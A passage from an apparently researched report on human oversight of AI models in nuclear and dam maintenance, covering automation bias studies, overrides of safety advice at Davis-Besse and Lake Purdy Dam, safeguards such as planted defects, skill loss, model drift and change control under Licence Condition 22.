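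A missing alarm can mislead people, just as a false one can. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites earlier research in which wrong prompts from detection software led readers of medical images to miss cancers that they had correctly identified without it. An inspector who passes a cracked weld after seeing a model's "clear" makes a similar mistake.

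Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, saw an AI estimate and could then change their answer. In 560 assessments, they moved their estimate to the AI's side of an important threshold 67 times. These changes corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38. The 38 are about 7 percent of all assessments, but that total includes cases where the AI was right, so the experts' error rate when the AI was wrong must have been higher. Under time pressure they gave in to the AI about as often, but their errors seemed to be larger.

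Experience helped more in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 cases with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, the share of cases that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 percent. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63 percent. With only 30 readings in each group, this isn't strong evidence that experts are immune. The result also concerns false alarms, and an expert who can dismiss a false mark may still miss an aneurysm that the software left unmarked.

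Average accuracy can rise even when accuracy falls on the cases that matter most. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a radiography experiment in which participants gave a diagnosis before and after seeing the AI's. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. On those figures, the AI would improve average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 26 percent of the time. Students improved by 4.4 points overall, but their accuracy fell by 3.4 points on images that showed disease. A plant that measured only average accuracy could miss a similar loss on defective welds, because most of its welds are sound.

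Results from inspection outside medicine are similar. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), testers looked for visual defects in video games. AI helped them detect subtle defects, but its errors made them less accurate. Testers who also had detailed background information coped better with the errors. For a weld inspector, this might include the weld's drawing, its repair history and the previous image.

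These findings may not carry over fully to experienced plant staff. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Where experts did work that resembled their own jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. However, most of the studies that found bias involved predictions, which are hard to check, and an engineer reviewing a forecast of a pump's remaining life faces the same difficulty.

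### Rejecting good advice

People also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public used an AI decision aid. The public followed wrong advice in 9 percent of results, and the cadets did so in about 4 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice, and the cadets were apparently no more willing than the public to accept correct advice. The experiment didn't test whether people overlook something that the AI fails to mention, so it can't show which error would be more common in maintenance.

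Distrust can be useful when the AI is wrong. Breast-screening clinics often have two people read each image, and *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* studied AI as the first reader. When the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if it came from AI rather than a person. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had found. Overall accuracy was lower with AI (80.8 percent versus 85 percent) because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

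A person and a model together often do worse than the better of the two alone, according to *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments. The combinations usually beat people working alone. The losses were greatest in tasks that required choosing between options, and combinations did better where people alone were more accurate than the AI alone. The case for human review is therefore strongest where inspectors have knowledge the model lacks. If a model is much better than the inspectors at reading one type of weld image, letting them overrule its alarms could make detection worse.

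The rule for inspection is therefore that an inspector may add a defect the model missed, but can't cancel one of its alarms without further evidence, such as a repeat scan. This removes most of the harm in the last two rows of the earlier table. It also adds work, because most alarms will be false where defects are rare, and the owner may need a quick way to settle the obvious ones.

### When people override in the unsafe direction

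Engineers and managers can also overrule sound advice to inspect or repair. Two cases show how this can happen without any AI.

In August 2001 the NRC asked owners of certain reactors to look for cracks around the tubes that pass through the reactor lid. The most vulnerable plants, including Davis-Besse in Ohio, were supposed to do so by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a planned outage in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but the two sides then agreed on a shutdown date of 16 February 2002.

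During the shutdown, workers found the hole in the lid. Acid from leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel, and a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the pressure. The NRC's Inspector General later concluded that the agency had made its decision largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

The acid had been corroding the lid for years, so the extra weeks probably added little to the hole. The owner did more harm earlier by putting off, for about a decade, cutting openings that would have let crews see and clean the top of the lid. The people involved in 2001 had authority, time, expert knowledge and explicit advice to inspect, but they also had a strong financial reason to wait. They would have had the same reason to resist a model's recommendation to inspect. The crew found the corrosion while looking for cracks, so a model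 that correctly predicted few cracks could have supported a delay that left the hole undiscovered.

A dispute over Lake Purdy Dam in Alabama is still unresolved. *A Hidden Weakness Beneath an Alabama Dam May Trigger a Catastrophic Flood* (Rabie, 2026) reports that Schnabel Engineering's 2020 risk analysis found the greatest danger to the 73-foot dam was water eroding its limestone foundation. Three of the six failure scenarios could happen in ordinary weather, and a failure could endanger nearly 1,000 people. More than 5 million gallons a day seeped through the foundation in 2015, and board minutes from 2019 put seepage at 7.6 million.

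The owner, Central Alabama Water, began an $86 million repair but stopped it after about a year, following a change of leadership and questions about whether the work was necessary and what it cost. BirminghamWatch's *Lake Purdy Dam Work Halted Without Public Explanation* (2026) reports that the contractor left the site on 23 December 2025. Two weeks earlier, the board had approved $22 million to finish the first phase.

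Central Alabama Water, which owns the dam, said in October 2025 that there was no imminent danger, partly because the reservoir was nine feet below full. At that level, it would take a 25-year storm, which has about a 4 percent chance of happening in any year, to bring the water to the top of the dam. The low level also reduces the pressure on the foundation. But the storm calculation is about water going over the dam, and Schnabel was more worried about water going under it. The utility planned a dye test to look for seepage.

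Nobody can yet say that stopping the repair was a mistake, because the dam hasn't failed and three independent experts disagreed about how best to continue. But BirminghamWatch reports that in July 2025 an engineer working for the utility warned that excavation downstream had already made the dam less safe than before the project, so stopping didn't return it to its earlier condition. No state inspector had to approve the decision to stop, because Alabama's dam safety programme is voluntary.

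Letting people override a model protects against its mistakes but also lets them reject its good advice. Proposals to remove safety work should therefore need the stricter justification, whether they come from a model, an engineer or the board.

### Three ways to strengthen the check

The most direct safeguard is to have inspectors record their judgement before they see the model's. Asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance, according to research that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises. It doesn't eliminate over-reliance if they can then change their answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists made their own estimates first but still abandoned 38 correct ones after seeing wrong AI advice.

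The owner should therefore keep the first answer and treat a defect as real if either the inspector or the model reported it, until a third person has examined the evidence. If the inspector and the model each flag 5 percent of sound welds, and their false alarms are independent, the third person would have to examine nearly 10 percent of the sound welds. The method also saves inspectors no time, because they still examine everything. It makes most sense for the most important welds, or for a random sample of the others.

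Another safeguard is to plant known defects among the normal work and see whether inspectors find them. Airports do this with software that adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. To test for automation bias, the owner has to pair some planted defects with a false "clear" from the model. If inspectors catch 14 out of 14 of these, the owner can claim with 95 percent confidence that they catch at least 80 percent of such defects, by the same calculation as in the 29-crack test. The 14 tests should be spread across different inspectors and days.

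Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", that an AI system in control rooms could similarly mix good and bad advice at random to keep operators alert. In maintenance, this is safer with recorded data than with live recommendations, because a coordinator can remove the planted cases before anyone schedules work. Planting many defects may make inspectors more alert than in ordinary work, which improves safety but makes the test less realistic.

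An owner can also require a second signature before anyone removes or postpones safety work. How much protection this adds depends on what the second reviewer sees. Suppose the first reviewer approves half of the model's wrong recommendations to skip a test. If the second reviewer sees those approvals and passes 80 percent of them, 40 percent of all the wrong recommendations get through. If the second reviewer works from the raw records instead and passes only 20 percent, 10 percent get through. These numbers are invented, but second readers in the screening study were less likely to correct a colleague's mistake than an AI system's, which is a reason to hide the first signature.

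| Safeguard | What it does best | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector judges first | Keeps the model from influencing the first search | Saves no inspection time, and people may still change a correct answer |
| Planted defects | Measures how often people catch the model's misses | Tests only the kinds of defect that someone thought to plant |
| Second signature for removing work | Slows down unsafe cuts by people as well as models | Adds little if the second person relies on the first |

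Explanations from the model are a less dependable safeguard. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An engineer can quickly check a marked crack by looking at the image, but can fully check a "clear" only by searching the whole image again. ONR suggests that systems show users how uncertain their outputs are. This could direct attention to doubtful cases, but only if the uncertainty figures are reliable, which Adelard doubts.

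### The price of disagreeing

Suppose planning software lets an engineer accept a recommendation with one click but requires a half-hour report to reject it. An engineer with doubts about 20 recommendations a week would need ten hours to reject them all, and would probably accept most of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably.

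Owners still have good reason to ask engineers why they overrode the model, because the explanations reveal where it fails. Davis-Besse also shows why a person who postpones an inspection should have to justify it. The owner can decide how much paperwork to require based on the decision's effect instead of whether it agrees with the model. An engineer who keeps a scheduled test against the model's advice would then write one line, while an engineer who follows its advice to drop the test would write a full justification.

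Managers shouldn't judge engineers by how rarely they override the model. If engineers override 2 percent of recommendations, the model may be very good or the engineers may have stopped checking. Planting errors in the recommendations can help distinguish the two. Managers also shouldn't criticise an engineer just because one extra inspection found nothing. If an inspection costs £20,000 and has a 5 percent chance of preventing £1 million in damage, it is worth £50,000 on average, even though it finds nothing 19 times out of 20.

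### Losing the skill to disagree

People who rely on a model for years may lose the ability to notice its mistakes. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that someone who stops monitoring a system because it usually works is no longer an effective backup, and they suggest keeping minimum qualifications for jobs that AI supports. ONR expects safety cases to address the loss of skills, particularly where people make the final decision or must take over when the AI is unavailable. Participants in RegLab #1 shared this concern, according to Nuclear News.

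New staff's skills could suffer most. Bye asks whether people who have only ever monitored and reviewed will be able to step in. An analyst who learned to read ultrasonic recordings before the model arrived has seen thousands of ordinary signals, but one who starts afterwards may see only those the model flags. Language-model assistants may cause a related problem. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which fluent AI help left people feeling they understood a subject well when they had learned the least. The experiments on wrong advice compare individual decisions, so they can't show how quickly inspectors would lose skill over ten years.

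With EPRI's model for reactor lids, analysts could lose most of their practice. The model flags about 3 percent of the data, so if review time fell in proportion, analysts would spend about three or four hours on each lid instead of 90 to 120. Those hours might be better practice because they contain the more difficult signals, but analysts would see far less data from normal metal.

An owner could preserve some of that practice by having analysts review every fifth lid in full without seeing the model's results. This would still save more than three quarters of the time over the five lids. The full reviews would also give the owner a regular chance to find flaws the model missed.

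## Whether the evidence survives changes in the asset, the data and the model

If analysts review a reactor lid in full and find that the model missed nothing, they have tested one version of the model on one set of recordings. The plant may run for another 40 years, during which its metal will age, crews will replace probes and sensors, and the supplier will probably offer many new versions of the model. With each change, the owner has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies.

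### How a frozen model becomes wrong

Drift is a change in the data or the asset after which a model no longer performs as it did in testing. A frozen model always gives the same output for the same input, but the inputs and their meaning can change.

Ageing can change the mix of defects. In an earlier example, a model met its 90 percent target by finding 98 percent of open cracks and 82 percent of tight ones. If four in five cracks are tight after 20 more years of service, the same software will find only about 85 percent of all cracks.

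Ageing can also make defects more common. In the earlier calculation, where 1 percent of welds were cracked, a weld that the model cleared had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being cracked. If 3 percent are cracked, the chance rises to about 1 in 300, even if the model's error rates stay the same.

New sensors can mislead a model too. If a replacement vibration probe reads 10 percent low, a pump vibrating at 4.8 millimetres per second will show 4.3, which is below the 4.5 limit. Even a correct recalibration can cause errors if the model was trained on data from a probe that read high. Curtiss-Wright (2026), a US supplier, warns that every plant instrument is open to measurement error, which can bias a model. Its method uses the laws of thermodynamics to check readings against each other.

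Changes in operation are harder to detect. A reactor that always ran at full power may start to follow demand, which makes its pumps stop and start more often. Or a crew may switch to a new lubricant, and a bearing with the same vibration may then wear out twice as fast. The readings still resemble the training data, but they no longer predict wear in the same way. ONR and the Environment Agency concluded from their 2023 pilot that an operator who moves an AI system to a new operation or phase should assume the existing training data is no longer adequate.

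The model can also change. Developers may retrain it on new data, which Adelard expects to introduce new errors, or a supplier may replace the underlying model without changing the product's name or screens.

### Controlling a change step by step

The owner of a model that reads X-ray images of welds, for example, starts by freezing everything that affects the output, including the weights, the alarm threshold and the program that resizes and brightens each image before the model processes it. The owner gives this version a number and stores a set of images with the outputs it produced. If the same images later produce different outputs, something has changed, even if nobody intended it. Because attackers can tamper with outside data, models and software, ONR also expects operators to keep rigorous records of where these came from.

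The owner then writes down the operating limits, which are the weld types, pipe thicknesses, exposures and X-ray machines that the tests covered. Software can reject an image from an unlisted machine. The limits should also cover combinations, because a model tested on thick pipes and on short exposures may never have been tested on a short exposure of a thick pipe.

In service, the owner monitors both the model's inputs and its errors. A shift in the average brightness of the images can show up within a day, but a rise in errors takes much longer to detect. Suppose a plant has five cracked welds a year and the model's detection rate falls from 90 to 70 percent. Even if the owner eventually learns that all five were cracked, the chance that the model misses two or more in the first year is only 47 percent. The owner still can't rely on inputs alone, because they look normal after a change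 like the new lubricant.

When something does change, an engineer judges its impact. ONR suggests asking whether the change affects the system's inputs, the quality of the data, the model's behaviour or the safety functions that depend on it. For the weld model, the answers might look like this:

| Change | What it may affect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new X-ray source | Inputs and data quality | Trials with cracked and sound specimens on the new source |
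| Retraining on new images | The model's behaviour on every image | The whole qualification test |
| A new computer running the same version | Probably nothing except rounding | A comparison of outputs on the stored images |
| Radiographers sample fewer cleared welds | How much safety depends on the model | The safety assessment, perhaps with a stricter detection target |

The last change is easy to miss because it leaves the software alone.

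After the tests, somebody independent of the developers decides whether to approve the new version. That person needs the results for each kind of defect, because two versions with the same score can make different mistakes. For example, both may find 90 of 100 cracks, but the new version could find six in thin pipes that the old one missed and miss six in thick pipes that the old one found. The new version would then be worse at finding cracks in thick pipes, despite having the same score.

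The owner should therefore keep the old version and run it beside the new one for at least one outage, and an engineer should examine every weld on which the two versions disagree. The plant can also go back to the old version, as long as it keeps the equipment and software needed to run it.

Repeated testing uses up specimens, because a test is no longer hidden once developers know which cracks a version of the model missed. An owner who retrained the model four times a year and tested each version on 29 new cracked specimens would need 116 a year.

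### Licence Condition 22 and models that keep learning

Some models continue to learn in service, adjusting their weights as new data arrive. This is attractive because the model can adapt as the plant ages, but after the first adjustment, the version in use is no longer the one that people tested.

At British nuclear sites this conflicts with Licence Condition 22, which requires the operator to control any modification or experiment that may affect safety. ONR's *LC22*, a guide for inspectors published in April 2026, defines a modification as "any alteration to buildings, plants, operations, processes or safety cases", and operations include maintenance, examination and testing. An operator who follows a model's recommendation to inspect welds every six years instead of every four has therefore made a modification, even if no equipment has changed. The guide also lists changes to safety-related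 software as modifications.

Licence Condition 22 requires the operator to classify each modification by its safety significance, justify it in writing and have the right people approve it before anyone carries it out. Where appropriate, the operator divides the work into stages, and ONR can require its own consent before each stage or order a halt. The condition doesn't mention machine learning, and it wouldn't cover a model that can't affect safety. But if a model that decides which welds people examine retrained itself every night, it would change before anybody had completed these steps, and it is hard to see how each night's version could comply.

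One way round this would be to approve the method of updating in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration already authorises plans for future changes to AI-based medical devices. This could work at a nuclear plant for a small adjustment, such as moving an alarm threshold within a range that engineers have fully tested. Updating a whole network this way would be riskier, even with an automatic test each night, because among 100 versions that each find just under 90 percent of cracks, a few could pass the 29-crack test by luck. It is simpler to train a copy of the model away from the plant, freeze it once a year, and put it through the modification process like any other change.

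Inspectors should confirm that the operator classified a change by its unmitigated consequence, which is what could happen if no safety system or other intervention limited the harm. ONR allows limited credit for proven safety systems that the change clearly doesn't affect, but only if they work without additional action. On that basis, an operator couldn't put a weld model in a low category just because a radiographer reviews its output. Changes in the top category, which could substantially increase radiological risk if planned or carried out badly, usually need ONR's approval first.

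ONR also tells inspectors to look for large modifications that an operator has inappropriately divided into small ones. Frequent model updates make this easy to do by accident. If an operator adds three months to a four-year inspection interval after each of eight updates, no single change looks important, but the interval grows to six years.

The operator must also keep a register of current and planned modifications and prevent conflicting ones from going ahead together. If a plant installs a new X-ray source and a new model in the same outage and detection gets worse, engineers may be unable to tell which change was responsible.

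Licence Condition 22 doesn't apply to dams. A US dam owner under Part 12D has an independent inspection every five years. A model that its supplier updates monthly would go through 60 versions between two inspections, so the owner would need its own process for managing changes to the model.

### A dam held at a new water level

Suppose the owner of an arch dam has kept the reservoir between 30 and 40 metres deep for ten years because a spillway gate was faulty. Developers trained a tree-based model on data from those years to predict how far the crest moves. An alarm sounds when a reading differs from the prediction by more than 3 millimetres. The owner has now repaired the gate and wants to hold the water at 45 metres.

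In this invented example, the downstream movement caused by the water grows with the fourth power of the depth, like the water term in the formula for Salamonde. It is 20 millimetres at 40 metres. At 45 metres it should be

20 × (45 ÷ 40)⁴ ≈ 32 millimetres

The model has no data for water levels above 40 metres, so it keeps predicting about 20 millimetres. If the owner raises the water one metre at a time, the reading from a healthy dam will differ from the prediction by about 2 millimetres at 41 metres and 4 millimetres at 42, where the alarm will sound. At 45 metres the difference will be 12 millimetres. A hydrostatic-season-time formula might come closer, but only if its water-level term, which was fitted to lower levels, still held above 40 metres.

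The alarm is technically correct, because the dam's behaviour is outside the model's training data, but it doesn't show whether the dam is damaged. The owner should have set 40 metres as the model's operating limit, and should switch to limits from a structural calculation before raising the water. If that calculation predicts 30 to 34 millimetres of movement at 45 metres, a reading of 32 is as expected, but a reading of 38 needs an explanation.

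Engineers should first check the reading against a second instrument. They can then look for other signs:

| Check | Suggests unfamiliar conditions | Suggests damage |
|---|---|---|
| Movement while the water level is steady | Slows down and stops | Continues or speeds up |
| Pattern along the dam | Neighbouring points move smoothly together | One block moves much more than its neighbours |
| Joints, seepage and water pressure | Change about as calculated | Change more than calculated, or keep changing |
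| Lowering the water from 45 to 43 metres | The crest moves back about 5 millimetres | The crest moves back much less |

None of these checks is conclusive. Concrete creeps under a new load and water pressure in the rock takes time to settle, so a sound dam may also move for some months. A crack that opens as the water rises and closes as it falls would pass the last check, though gauges across the joints or a total movement well above the calculated range might reveal it. The owner should therefore raise the water in steps and hold each level long enough to compare the readings with the calculation.

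Retraining the model on readings at the new level would be the quickest way to silence the alarm, but it could hide real damage. If the crest has moved 36 millimetres and a crack accounts for 4 of them, the retrained model will treat all 36 as normal and the 4-millimetre discrepancy will disappear. Engineers therefore have to establish that the dam is sound before they retrain the model on the new readings.

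The developers should also wait for a full year of data, because the deeper reservoir covers more of the upstream face, so the concrete there warms and cools less and the seasonal movement may shrink. They should keep the old readings in the training data too. If the owner holds the water constant at 45 metres, the new readings contain no information about what happens when the level changes, and a model trained on them alone would fail at the next drawdown.

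### An assistant that its supplier updates

Changes to a dam formula with five coefficients are easy to control. An engineer who refits it can list the old and new coefficients on one page, and anyone can calculate how much the predictions differ at each water level. The owner also decides when to refit it.

A language-model assistant has more parts that can change. The supplier may replace the language model, the search engine that selects documents, or the standing instructions. New documents also change the results. If a plant adds 5,000 reports, an existing report about an early bearing failure may drop from third place in a search to thirtieth. Freezing the documents would make the assistant less safe, because it would leave out new information such as last month's failure at another plant. The owner can instead record which documents and which software version produced each answer that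 an engineer relied on.

Before accepting an update, the owner could run 300 stored questions for which engineers know the right records. If the assistant finds the right record every time, the 3 ÷ n rule supports a claim that it misses fewer than 1 in 100, but only for questions like those. Engineers would also have to read the written answers, since two differently worded answers can both be right. If the supplier makes updates without notice, running the questions weekly might at least show that something has changed. It would be better for the contract to require notice and let the plant keep the old version until it has finished testing the new one. ONR wants supply contracts to support secure, traceable updates, and holds the operator legally accountable whatever the contract says.

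Atomic Canyon and Idaho National Laboratory plan to develop benchmarks for generative AI in nuclear plants, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks*. Atomic Canyon considers existing benchmarks insufficient for the industry. A shared benchmark could catch an update that made an assistant worse at every plant, but each plant would still need to test the assistant with questions about its own records.

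US operators and suppliers have published little in 2026 about how they control versions. Austin's March slides on NIVA, the industry's search assistant, describe weekly technical meetings and an oversight committee that includes five utilities, and state that partner organisations control their own data. Neither the slides nor the World Nuclear News report on the August launch explains who tests an update or whether a plant can refuse one. Atomic Canyon has released the search models openly, so an owner could keep a copy of one version, but perhaps not of the rest of the product. The company's software runs on site at Diablo Canyon in California, which may give the plant more control over updates.

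The subject isn't prominent at the regulator's meetings either. The programme for the March 2026 symposium, in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*, includes talks by Constellation and Westinghouse, but no talk has version control in its title. The most relevant item was a draft report on a tabletop exercise by the NRC and two national laboratories. An earlier talk described the project as a preliminary safety analysis of condition monitoring based on machine learning.

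Numbered versions, independent tests and written approvals are all traditional software assurance, and they work for a frozen model. The claim in *Sustainable AI for Nuclear* that traditional assurance "does not apply to learning systems" therefore seems too strong. Devineni, the lead AI scientist at the utility Duke Energy, made it at the NRC's September 2025 workshop, where he went further than most. US quality-assurance rules for safety-related equipment already require design changes to receive controls equivalent to those on the original design. But an owner can't assume that a retrained model has kept the good results of the previous version. Most search assistants fall outside the quality-assurance rules because plants don't class them as safety-related, so much depends on what each utility chooses to require.

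Suppliers have reasons to update models often and share them widely. In Nuclear Engineering International's *Working smarter in nuclear*, Brad Fox of Nuclearn describes a planned marketplace where utilities could share or buy trained models, which would improve as more plants used them. Each improvement would change the model at every plant using it, so a plant in Illinois that adopted a model from Georgia would have to check it on its own equipment first, then again after each update.

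### Safety cases that change with the evidence

Engineers usually write a safety case before a system enters service and revise it by hand when something changes. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey that found this work costly and error-prone. The survey also found that engineers tend to overestimate how much of the case a change affects, which leads to needless retesting.

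Abeywickrama and colleagues propose linking each claim in the case to its evidence and to monitors on the running system. If a monitor detects that an assumption no longer holds, or if confidence in a claim falls below a set level such as 0.95, software would reopen the claim. After an update, engineers would sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then renew the evidence for the invalid and uncertain ones, taking account of its cost and how much each claim matters for safety.

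So far the researchers have built only the part of their method used during design. Monitoring in service and updating after a change are still proposals. Their plug-in rewrites part of the safety case when the results of a probability calculation change, but they still link the results of a second verification tool by hand. Their example is an imaginary robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops when it passes a higher one. People wrote those rules, so the example doesn't show how the method would handle a trained model.

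ONR has suggested a less automated version, in which an operator would start with strict controls, count false alarms and misses in early operation, and later remove any controls the results show to be unnecessary. The suggestion also came out of sandbox discussions, and no plant has yet reported doing this with a trained model. The nearest established practice is the adjustable calibration backstop for pressure transmitters, which doesn't involve machine learning.

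Automatic updating could also restore confidence too easily. Suppose an owner is 95 percent sure that a weld model misses 10 percent of cracks, and thinks that if it doesn't, it misses 30 percent. If the model misses one crack, Bayes' theorem lowers that confidence to 86 percent and the claim reopens. If it then finds the next five cracks, confidence rises to nearly 96 percent and the software could close the claim again, perhaps before anyone has worked out why the model missed the first one. If that crack was of a new type, finding five easier ones is no evidence that the model would find another of that type. Abeywickrama and colleagues would reserve manual work for high-stakes cases, which should include closing a reopened claim about a reactor weld.
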